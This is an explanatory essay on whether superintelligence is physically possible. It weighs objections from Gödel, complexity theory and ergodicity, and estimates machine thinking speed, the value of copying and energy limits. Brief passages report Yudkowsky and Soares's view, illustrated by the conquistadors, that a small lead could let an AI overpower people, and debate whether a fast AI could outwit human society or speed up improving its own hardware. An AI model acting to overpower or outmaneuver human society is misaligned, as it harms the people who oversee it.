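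All animals are limited by slow nerve signals. A nerve fiber carries a pulse by moving charged atoms across its membrane, and even in the fastest fibers the pulse travels at only about 100 meters per second. Electrical signals travel about a million times faster in metal wires, which no animal has evolved, and transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. Doubling the speed of an insulated fiber requires roughly doubling its diameter, which makes its cross-section four times as large. Faster wiring therefore takes up more room and pushes the parts of the brain further apart.

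Evolution also works by small changes, and natural selection favors a change only if it immediately helps the animals that have it. The nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several meters. The route was direct in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and no series of small, useful changes led from that route to a shorter one in the giraffe. Brains evolved in the same way. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Primates can't inherit this dense packing from birds, but an engineer could combine it with a primate's larger brain.

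The last constraint is time. MIRI argues that humans are a young species and that evolution has barely begun to explore the possible designs for generally intelligent minds. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or roughly 10,000 generations. However, fossils show that our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over three million years, but have not grown for at least the last hundred thousand and may have shrunk slightly. Growth probably stopped more because the disadvantages of a larger brain outweighed its benefits than because evolution ran out of time. This supports the argument equally well, since those disadvantages came from being an animal rather than from physical limits on intelligence. The shortage of time matters more for particular skills. Writing is about 5,000 years old and calculus about 350, so natural selection has had almost no chance to make people good at either.

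### Impossible or just infeasible

Some critics of the argument say that no computer could do what a brain does, which would make the second premise false for computers. Others accept that the right program could exist but deny that anyone could find it. If this second group is correct, all four premises still hold and superintelligence is physically possible, but no one will ever be able to build it.

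Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, similarly sorts skeptical arguments about language models by whether they claim that human-level language is impossible to compute, too slow to compute, beyond what the models can represent, or impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. He finds that a surprising number are claims about learning, even when they sound like claims about what is possible at all.

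### Penrose on thought that no computer could carry out

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known objection to the possibility of superintelligence in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two later books. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) sets out both versions and argues against them. Both rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements about arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G." If the rules proved G, they would contradict themselves, so consistent rules cannot prove G, which makes G true.

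Lucas argued that a computer follows fixed rules and so can never prove its own G, whereas a person can see that G is true. Penrose's version supposes that a set of rules, F, contains every method of proof available to a human mathematician. The mathematician trusts her own methods, so she concludes that F is consistent and that its G is true. But she has then established G by human methods, all of which F was supposed to contain. Penrose concludes that no such F exists and that the brain must use some physical process that computers cannot simulate.

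The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out the main difficulty in 1960, which is that a person has to know the rules are consistent to see that G is true. A computer following the rules can prove "if these rules are consistent, then G." So a person who can't independently establish that the rules are consistent has no advantage over the computer, and nobody could do that for a set of rules as complicated as a whole mind.

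Alan Turing objected that the argument works only if the machine never makes mistakes. "This is not a requirement for intelligence," he said (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* replies that random errors would not help, because machines that make random choices have the same limits as machines that don't. That is correct, but it misses the strongest part of Turing's point, which is that mathematicians make mistakes too, so they are not the perfectly reliable provers that Lucas and Penrose need them to be.

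A newer argument, *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018), does not use Gödel's theorem but has a similar weakness. It concludes that at least some human being cannot be both computable and "sound in a specific sense." A reader can accept this and still hold that the human is computable but not sound. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, grants that human reasoning would face the same limit if it is also a finite formal system.

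Even if Penrose is right, his objection applies only to digital computers, not to machines in general. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose suggests that thought may be a kind of computation that an ordinary computer can't perform. An artificial device that used the same unknown physics could then think as well as a brain. There is little evidence for such physics. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 don't settle whether Penrose is right, since a formal system can contain all of them. But they include results that human mathematicians had failed to find for decades, so machines evidently have plenty of mathematics to discover within Gödel's limit.

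### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that AI can never equal human intelligence, for mathematical reasons. Unlike Penrose, they propose no new physics. In a recent defense of the book, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they call themselves strict materialists and say that their argument does not depend on the speed of computers. They say that computers run algorithms, which carry out mathematical models. They describe the brain as a *complex system*, one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and never settles into a fixed set of possible states. They argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system, so nobody can program a computer to behave like one.

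Their main technical argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over a long stretch of a single history equals the average over many separate histories. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5 percent per round. A typical player wins and loses equally often, and each pair of one win and one loss multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the crowd's average wealth has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has half a percent of her money left.

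Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machine learning assumes the future will resemble a sample of the past. People and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a model that made few errors on old data may fail on new data. This is a weakness of current methods. But the gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model, since one line of arithmetic describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a simple example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which means that non-ergodicity alone isn't enough to establish their conclusion.

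Landgrebe and Smith also discuss the reply that brains are physical and computers can simulate physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the strongest form of this idea, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith object that this is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and everything that enters from outside. Both points are fair, but the argument from brains doesn't depend on Deutsch's principle. It requires only that some other physical system can predict and steer as well as a brain, even if it doesn't replicate a brain's every particle.

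Later in the essay, Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulating a brain in principle is compatible with their thesis, which concerns the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models." Their objection is therefore about feasibility, although they use the word "impossible." The computer scientist Rapaport makes this his main criticism in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes a "logical cannot," such as Turing's proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will halt, from an "epistemic cannot," meaning that nobody currently knows how. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert a logical cannot but support it only with an epistemic one. They write in their book that complex systems fit no "known" type of mathematical model, and they base the claim that none will ever be found on the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg.

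When the first edition came out, Smith told the University at Buffalo that overcoming the barriers would take a bigger revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a largely admiring review, replies that "never" is a very long time. He also points out that people can build things they can't model. A program that rewrites itself as it runs may be impossible to predict mathematically, but it still runs. Language models are a better example, because their developers can't explain most of what the weights do.

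Rapaport also denies that a machine has to imitate the brain closely. People act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes, so a machine could too. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof that it will have none. Weather forecasting supports him, because partial emulations of the weather forecast it better than any person can. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) use the same example in *Why machines do not understand*, where they say that a computer can emulate a mind only partially, as a forecast does the weather.

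The 2026 essay predicts that machines fail on material absent from their training, which can already be tested. It also holds that high test scores often reflect leaked answers. There is good evidence of leaks. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce from memory some of the official solutions to a popular programming test. It also audited 138 of the test's problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not show that ability is absent. Leaked answers can't explain the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the AI results that Genewein and colleagues list, because nobody had an answer to leak.

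### Van Rooij and colleagues on learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) concede even more by assuming that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They claim that nobody can find such a program by machine learning, which makes it "possible in principle but provably infeasible."

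Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect flawless records of situations and what people did in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The method doesn't have to work every time. The resulting program only has to fit within a given amount of memory and do slightly better than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviors are humanlike in each situation, a random guess succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program must beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complicated.

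The proof starts from a puzzle about strings of bits, where each string is labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does meaningfully better than chance, and the solver has to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that, under standard assumptions, this puzzle is *intractable*, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows so fast with the length of the strings that no computer could solve it for long ones. Suppose Ingenia had a fast, reliable method. The solver could run it on the labeled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if repeated attempts failed, they would not be. That would solve the puzzle quickly, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys"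 that look human only until someone tests them rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this proof. The proof requires Ingenia's method to work on every kind of data that a computer can generate quickly, including data that have nothing to do with people. If we replace "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet," a large collection of photographs, the same steps would prove that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The proof would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

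Human behavior is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and a method suited to that structure can succeed where a general one would fail. The hardest data to learn from would be something like the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that human behavior is like that. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) raises the same doubt about mathematics, where finding proofs is provably hard in the worst case but the cases that mathematicians care about may be much easier.

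Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behavior *can* be learned, and nobody else has proved it either. Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their view. In a 2026 Radboud University news release, they say that research based on AI models will never adequately replicate human thought.

Guerzhoy's later paper adds an argument from evolution. A physical process produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident, or computer science's widely believed conjecture that P does not equal NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than to check) is false. He finds it easier to doubt the conjecture than to believe in the accident. The argument counts against the broader claim that no feasible process can produce a mind, but it doesn't answer the theorem directly, because our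 ancestors did not evolve by studying records of human behavior.

The theorem would also matter less for superintelligence than for artificial people. Ingenia fails if her program does not act like a human, even if it does something cleverer. A superintelligence would only have to predict people better than they predict one another.

### How much room, and whether anyone can find it

Even if every premise is true, the argument does not show how far machines could surpass humans. The conclusion would be correct even if the best negotiator physics allows were only slightly better than the best human one. A machine could have far more energy, faster signals and a larger "brain" than any animal, but nobody knows how much better it would predict or steer as a result.

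The biological evidence linking brain size to intelligence is mixed. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps control movement. Among people, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found in a 2015 review that brain volume correlates at only 0.24 with intelligence test scores, so it accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. But a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans have gone to the Moon. It is hard to say how much of that difference in achievement comes from better brains and how much from language and accumulated knowledge.

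Yudkowsky and Soares think a small lead might be enough. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated other peoples with modest advantages in technology and planning, though both sides had the same kind of brain. But the conquistadors had local allies and brought epidemics with them, which weakens the example. It also doesn't show how large a lead physics allows.

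The argument also does not show that anyone can find the design. Skeptic suggests that the brain puts an upper bound on the difficulty, since engineers could in the worst case copy it. That bound may be very high, and Landgrebe and Smith's point about the missing measurements is a strong reason to think so. The article also distinguishes the goal, a machine with general intelligence, from the paths to it. Better algorithms, faster hardware and more detailed brain scans could each lead there, so a dead end on one path need not block the others unless they share the same obstacle.

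Evolution produced one such design without understanding anything, but it took more than half a billion years from the first nervous systems. We also can't infer from our own existence that this was likely, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where it happened. Crows provide some independent evidence, since their ancestors split from ours more than 300 million years ago and they still evolved the ability to make tools and solve puzzles that apes find hard. Much of the evolution of intelligence was therefore probably not a fluke. But only one lineage went on to build telescopes, and we can't judge from a single case how hard that last step was.

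## Thinking speed and the number of copies

Machines could have two advantages over brains that are fairly easy to quantify. They can run faster, and people can copy them. Critics have objected strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate that machines could think 10,000 times as fast as people, partly because it is easy to mistake for a claim about today's AI.

### The 10,000-times calculation

A transistor can switch a billion times per second, while a fast neuron spikes a hundred times per second, so the transistor is ten million times faster. But one switch does far less work than one spike, so the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supposes that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of a single spike. On that assumption, a machine would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. It would get through a person's eight-hour working day in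 about three seconds and a year of thought in 53 minutes.

The figure of 1,000 counts only steps that must follow one another. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors that together represent the strength of a neuron's signal. As the signal travels, it goes through 999 interactions, each depending on the outcome of the one before, so the transistors have to change state 1,000 times in sequence. They consider this estimate very generous to the brain, because biological computation tends to do many things at once. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman made a supporting argument in the 1980s. People recognize a picture in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row, so most of the work must happen in parallel.

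However, nobody has measured how many steps each spike would take. The calculation covers passing a signal along but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that computation would take, though they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 steps in a row. If each spike took 100,000 steps, the machine would be only a hundred times as fast as a brain, and if it took ten million, the machine would have no speed advantage.

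The estimate is meant as a lower bound on the thinking speed that is physically possible. If transistors that already exist could do the work of neurons this quickly, physics must allow at least that speed. The argument assumes that somebody has already worked out how to make the transistors do that work. It doesn't estimate how fast any existing AI thinks, and today's language models do not imitate the brain spike by spike.

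### Erdil's objection

Before the book came out, the AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) objected to comparisons of this kind in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He argued that a clock cycle is too short for a chip to do anything useful. NVIDIA's A100 AI chip takes about 30 cycles to read a number from the nearest memory and at least 200 to read one from the next nearest.

Language models spend most of their time on *matrix multiplication*, which combines large tables of weights with the numbers that represent the text so far. Erdil found that an A100 chip took about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to make good use of the chip. A typical model had about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each, and these had to run one after another. Generating one token therefore took at least 200 × 100 microseconds,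 or 20 milliseconds, which limited the model to 50 tokens per second.

In 20 milliseconds, a one-gigahertz clock completes 20 million cycles and a fast neuron can fire twice. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He recommended comparing throughput instead. He estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, while a model used 10^11 to 10^12 FLOPs per token. Hardware with the throughput of one brain could therefore have generated 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

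His limit of 50 tokens per second depended partly on cost. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. To get near this, an operator would have to divide each layer among many chips and leave most of their arithmetic units idle, which would be expensive but physically possible.

Commenters also pointed out that matrix multiplication needs few sequential steps. Each number in the result is a sum of many small products. Hardware with enough arithmetic units could calculate all the products at once, then add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Adding 16,384 numbers this way takes only 14 rounds. Counting the initial multiplication as one more step, 200 matrix multiplications would take 3,000 sequential steps. Even at ten clock cycles per step, a token would need 30,000 cycles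 instead of 20 million, and the model could produce about 33,000 tokens per second. This figure is idealized because it ignores the time signals take to travel between the arithmetic units.

An engineer who works on AI chips described hardware of this kind, with a separate multiplying circuit for each of the 175 billion weights in the language model GPT-3. It would need roughly 310,000 times as many of these circuits as an NVIDIA H100 chip contains, but the engineer calculated that it could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Someone replied that a larger network, with 10^15 circuits, would cover about two square kilometers if built on a single chip, and that the speed of light would limit a clock shared by the whole chip to about 300 kilohertz. The engineer answered that a designer would use thousands of smaller chips, each with its own clock, connected by optical links. This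 would avoid the need for a shared clock, but messages between the chips would still delay each token.

Another commenter compared power density instead of clock speeds. A desktop processor gives off roughly 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimeter as a brain, and designers can usually turn extra power into a faster clock. This suggests that brains run far below the speed physics allows. The comparison is rough, though, because it uses the volume of the bare chip. A rack of computers, with its wiring and cooling, gives off much less heat per cubic centimeter.

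Erdil left open that AI could think faster than people, but denied that it was ten million times faster. He expected any advantage to come from throughput and better software. He also insisted that comparisons of speed take quality into account. GPT-3.5 generated tokens faster than the more capable GPT-4, and a pocket calculator is faster than either at arithmetic, but few people would say that the calculator thinks faster.

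### The argument over the book's version

The same dispute resumed when the book appeared. One critic thought a spike did the work of far more than 1,000 transistor operations, perhaps billions. A defender replied that the critic should have counted sequential steps instead of transistors. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors, but they work in parallel. If one multiplication takes about eight clock cycles, 1,000 cycles are enough for 125 multiplications in a row.

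Part of the disagreement came from the book's phrase "modern hardware," which referred to the transistors themselves. Some readers took it to mean present-day AI chips running present-day models, which don't think 10,000 times as fast as people. One critic, who had called the claim utterly false, withdrew the objection after reading the argument about power. Another still doubted that a very fast AI could outwit human society, which is a separate question from how fast it could think.

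On this reading, the estimate is reasonable if 1,000 steps per spike is not far too low. But we can't use it to work out how fast a language model works, which we have to measure.

### Token speeds in 2026

The standard speed of the leading models was still close to Erdil's figure in early November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated 50 to 67 tokens per second, depending on its effort setting. At their highest settings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon generated 89 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 94.

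Some services are much faster. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that a small group of customers could run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. The service runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. In May, VentureBeat reported 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are more conventional, to run Astra up to eight times faster than its standard mode.

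The highest speed in the table below comes from Groq 3 LPX, a specialized system. NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on it with Gemma 4, a smaller model with 31 billion weights. For comparison, a person speaks about 150 words per minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens per second if a token is three quarters of a word.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
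|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 50–67 | 15–20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort | 94 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 225 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,030 |

The new hardware is much faster than Erdil assumed. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives speeds of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more for models with several trillion weights. Its example is Kimi K3, which has about three trillion weights in 93 layers. At 1,000 tokens per second, each layer would take about 11 microseconds, or each multiplication about 5 if a layer contains two, whereas Erdil had allowed 100 microseconds. The true time may be somewhat longer, because many services use a small model to guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check the guesses together.

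To reach 10,000 times the speed of human speech, a model would have to generate about 33,000 tokens per second. Groq 3 LPX reaches about a tenth of that speed when running a model with about one percent as many weights as Kimi K3. Larger models are generally slower because they need more computation and have to move more data (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). People may think several times faster than they speak, which would reduce every figure in the last column.

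The comparison also assumes that people and models need about the same number of words to solve a problem. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 took over ten minutes to begin its answer at the highest effort setting. At 94 tokens per second, it could have generated about 59,000 tokens of reasoning in that time, which a person would need almost five hours to say aloud. If an expert could solve the same problem in an hour, the model would be only about six times as fast. A fairer measure is the time each takes to finish a task that both can do well. One commenter on Erdil's post suggested that the models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people by this measure.

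The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, lists ways to make models much faster still. Engineers could train a model to reach conclusions in a few passes that it now reaches through long written reasoning. They could give it a vocabulary so large that a few tokens could make up a whole program, and they could build its weights permanently into a chip's circuits. The essay's guess is that a programming task that took a model 1,500 milliseconds might eventually take about 10.

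Speed alone, without cleverness, can also win narrow contests. A financial trader who is a nanosecond faster may get most of the trades, and a robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by reacting to the human's hand as it moves. But we can infer little from these examples about tasks in which nobody is competing to react first.

### One fast mind or many slower ones

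Operators of AI models usually have to choose between running a few copies quickly and running many copies slowly. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it can then use them to produce the next token for hundreds of conversations at once. Large batches like this raise throughput by using much of the arithmetic hardware that would sit idle with a small batch, but they slow down each conversation.

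Engineers can speed up a small batch by dividing each matrix multiplication among many chips and then combining the results. But as NVIDIA explains, the chips need time to set up every transfer, however small, and with small batches this setup can take more time than the division saves. Groq 3 LPX reduces the delay by using software to work out, before the model starts, the exact clock cycle on which each of the system's 256 chips will send and receive data.

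Memory also limits how many copies can run at once. Owen (2026) explains in *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* that every request needs space on the chips for its own record of the text so far. A Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at four bits each, so the weights alone would fill about 35 wafers.

Prices give a rough idea of the cost of speed. In February 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast as the standard version cost $225 per million output tokens on long inputs, compared with $37.50. For the price of one fast copy writing continuously, a customer could run 15 standard copies, which together would produce six times as many tokens. OpenAI charges a smaller premium. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists fast mode at twice the standard price, and work that can wait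 at half price. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI promises up to 2.5 times the speed in *Fast mode for API Customers*.

Better engineering can also ease the trade-off between speed and the number of copies. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that Cerebras now uses other companies' chips to read each prompt and keeps its own for writing the answer. This produces five times as many tokens per megawatt without slowing the output.

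Whether it is better to run fewer minds at higher speed depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. In the discussion of Erdil's post, one commenter estimated that hardware able to run about 9,300 minds at human speed could instead run 74 minds at 125 times human speed. Suppose a project needs 100 years of thought, and 10 of those years consist of steps that each depend on the one before. The 9,300 slow minds would finish the other 90 years of work quickly but still need about 10 years for the sequence. The 74 fast minds would finish the sequence in 29 days and the rest in about four more. If none of the work had to happen in order, both groups would finish in about four days.

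This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If part of a job can't be divided, the whole job takes at least as long as that part, however many workers are added. If a tenth of the work is sequential, even an unlimited number of copies can finish at most ten times as fast as one copy.

### What copying adds

In their report for Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve:

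- *Input and output speed*: a language model can read several books in seconds.
- *Processing speed*: with more hardware, an AI can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once.
- *Working memory and memorization*: an AI can hold far more in mind than a person, and today's models have already memorized large parts of the internet.
- *Substrate independence*: an AI can move to a different computer, perhaps even while it is running.
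- *Lossless replication*: people can copy, back up, pause and restore an AI, including everything it remembers.
- *Sharing of experience*: one copy can learn from what happened to another.

Replication matters most when a skill takes a long time to learn. A hospital that wants another surgeon has to find someone who has trained for a decade or more, while a company can duplicate a model by copying a file. Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes would take two minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, though the company would still need enough chips to run the new copy. It can also duplicate an AI agent mid-task. If an agent has spent a day learning how a large program works, a hundred copies can start the next day with the same knowledge.

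Copies with identical weights can also directly share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies each work on different examples, and each calculates how to change its weights to improve its performance. A computer can average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so that each one benefits from all the examples. Developers already train large models in much this way. People, by contrast, have to put what they have learned into words, which their listeners then have to interpret.

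Most models don't keep learning like this once customers are using them. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge, for instance, stops at April 30, 2026. If a copy of such a model solves a hard problem after training, it can leave notes for other copies, but its weights stay the same until the developer trains the model again. Genewein and colleagues add that a model sometimes can't learn to make decisions just by watching someone else make them. A record may show that a doctor prescribed a drug and the patient recovered, but leave out the symptom that led the doctor to choose it. A copy that learned only from the record might prescribe the drug to the wrong patients.

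The DeepMind report also discusses the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has benefits. Because people can exchange so little information, they have to build detailed mental models of the world and of one another, and find general ideas that express a lot in a few words. Machines that can send each other everything may never need to do this. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, though they don't know whether this is enough.

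Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, but if they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. Developers can vary the copies' instructions or training to make their errors differ, but the more the copies' weights differ, the harder it is for them to directly share what they learn.

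Doing without sleep is a much smaller advantage than copying. A week has 168 hours, so a machine that never stops works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. Being able to pause may be just as useful. Genewein and colleagues point out, for example, that an AI could be switched off during a long space voyage.

Many copies can do a lot of work in a short time. About 10,000 OpenAI agents found the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (Live Science, 2026). That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 100 years for a single agent working nonstop. A single agent might have needed less time, since many of the 10,000 may have repeated one another's work or followed ideas that led nowhere.

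### Work that copies can't speed up

Copies are most useful when a problem allows many independent attempts and there is a reliable way to recognize success. If each attempt at a proof has a 10 percent chance of working, 22 independent attempts give about a 90 percent chance that at least one will. But copies can't speed up an argument by dividing up its steps if each step must be finished before the next can begin. Copies also don't help if every attempt will fail because the model lacks a necessary idea.

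A faster mind can shorten a chain of reasoning, but it still has to wait for anything that happens outside the computer. A commenter on Erdil's post gave the example of designing a better engine. Suppose an AI does ten years of design work in a day and proposes 1,000 engines. A factory takes a month to build them all in parallel, and another month to test them under extreme loads that imitate years of use. If the AI needs ten such cycles, the project takes about 20 months, compared with 100 years for human designers. Although the AI thinks about 3,650 times as fast as they do, it finishes only about 60 times as fast. Thinking a million times faster would save only another ten days, because the other 20 months go to building and testing.

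Many other projects have similar delays. The same commenter noted that making a new computer chip takes months of machine time, which limits how quickly AI could improve its own hardware. Software is usually quicker to test, but not always. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast mode is beginning to let them complete several rounds in a working day. This is possible only when most of the delay comes from waiting for the model. If an experiment involves training another AI for twelve hours, a faster assistant can write the code and analyze the results sooner, but the training still takes twelve hours.

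Another commenter thought a fast AI could avoid many of these delays by replacing most physical tests with simulations, designing products that are easy to test, and choosing projects that grow quickly. A population of fruit flies, for example, can double its total mass every two days, and an AI might learn to make living cells grow into useful structures. The first commenter replied that nobody could build good enough simulators from the existing scientific record, because researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished and describe their methods vaguely. The AI would have to run new experiments, and mammalian cells can take weeks to grow into complex structures.

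They disagreed mainly about how many experiments the AI would need. While waiting two days for flies to breed, a mind 10,000 times as fast as a person's could do 55 years of thinking. It could use that time to learn as much as possible from its earlier results and plan the next experiment carefully, which might reduce the number of experiments from hundreds to a few. The size of the reduction depends on how much a single experiment can reveal, which varies by field.

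## Energy, heat and size

Running more copies of a mind, or running it faster, takes more power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. How much more thinking a machine could do depends on how much more physics would allow for the same energy, and on whether the machine can use more power than a brain.

### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. A simple memory cell could be a box divided by a partition, with a single gas molecule in the left half for 0 or the right half for 1. To erase the bit, we have to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. We can remove the partition and push the molecule leftward with a piston. A single molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *k*_B*T*/*V*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and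 *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Halving the volume against that pressure takes *k*_B*T* ln 2 of work, all of which leaves the box as heat. No other method releases less heat on average. Erasure turns two possible states of the memory into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the disorder of the surroundings to rise by at least as much as the disorder of the memory falls.

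At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this *Landauer limit* is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, enough for roughly 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. A colder computer could use less energy to erase each bit, but in a warm room even an ideal refrigerator would use up all the energy saved. Total energy use would fall only somewhere naturally cold, such as deep space.

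The limit applies only to erasing information. Changing every 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0 erases nothing, because repeating the step restores the original. In principle, a computer can do any calculation in *reversible* steps like this one, and give off as little heat as its designers want if it runs slowly enough. Nobody has built a large, useful computer of this kind. Michael Frank, who works on the problem, thinks it would take far more precise engineering than today's best devices.

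### How much a brain computes

Neurons don't do arithmetic, so nobody can just count a brain's FLOPs. In Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.

Carlsmith's main method starts from the synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and together they handle very roughly 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. If one FLOP captures what matters about each spike arriving at a synapse, then 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. Allowing 100 FLOPs instead, to cover learning and the processing inside each neuron's branches, raises the range to 10^15 to 10^17. Carlsmith also scaled up from AI programs that recognize images, by guessing what share of the visual cortex does comparable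 work, and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. He warned that these were rough calculations in an unsettled field.

In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started from energy instead. The insulation around a nerve fiber has gaps, and a passing pulse discharges the membrane at each one. Merkle calculated that recharging the membrane at one gap takes 5 × 10^−15 joules, so a brain that used 10 watts only for this could do it 2 × 10^15 times per second.

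Later work has not narrowed the range. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) gets 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second by counting neuron or synapse firings. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) settles on 10^16, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. More data on the brain may not help much, because the estimate depends on which events count as operations.

### Why a FLOP is not an erasure

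Twenty watts could power seven million times as many erasures as the 10^15 operations in Carlsmith's central estimate. Erasures and operations are different things, so this ratio does not mean that the brain is seven million times less efficient than it could be.

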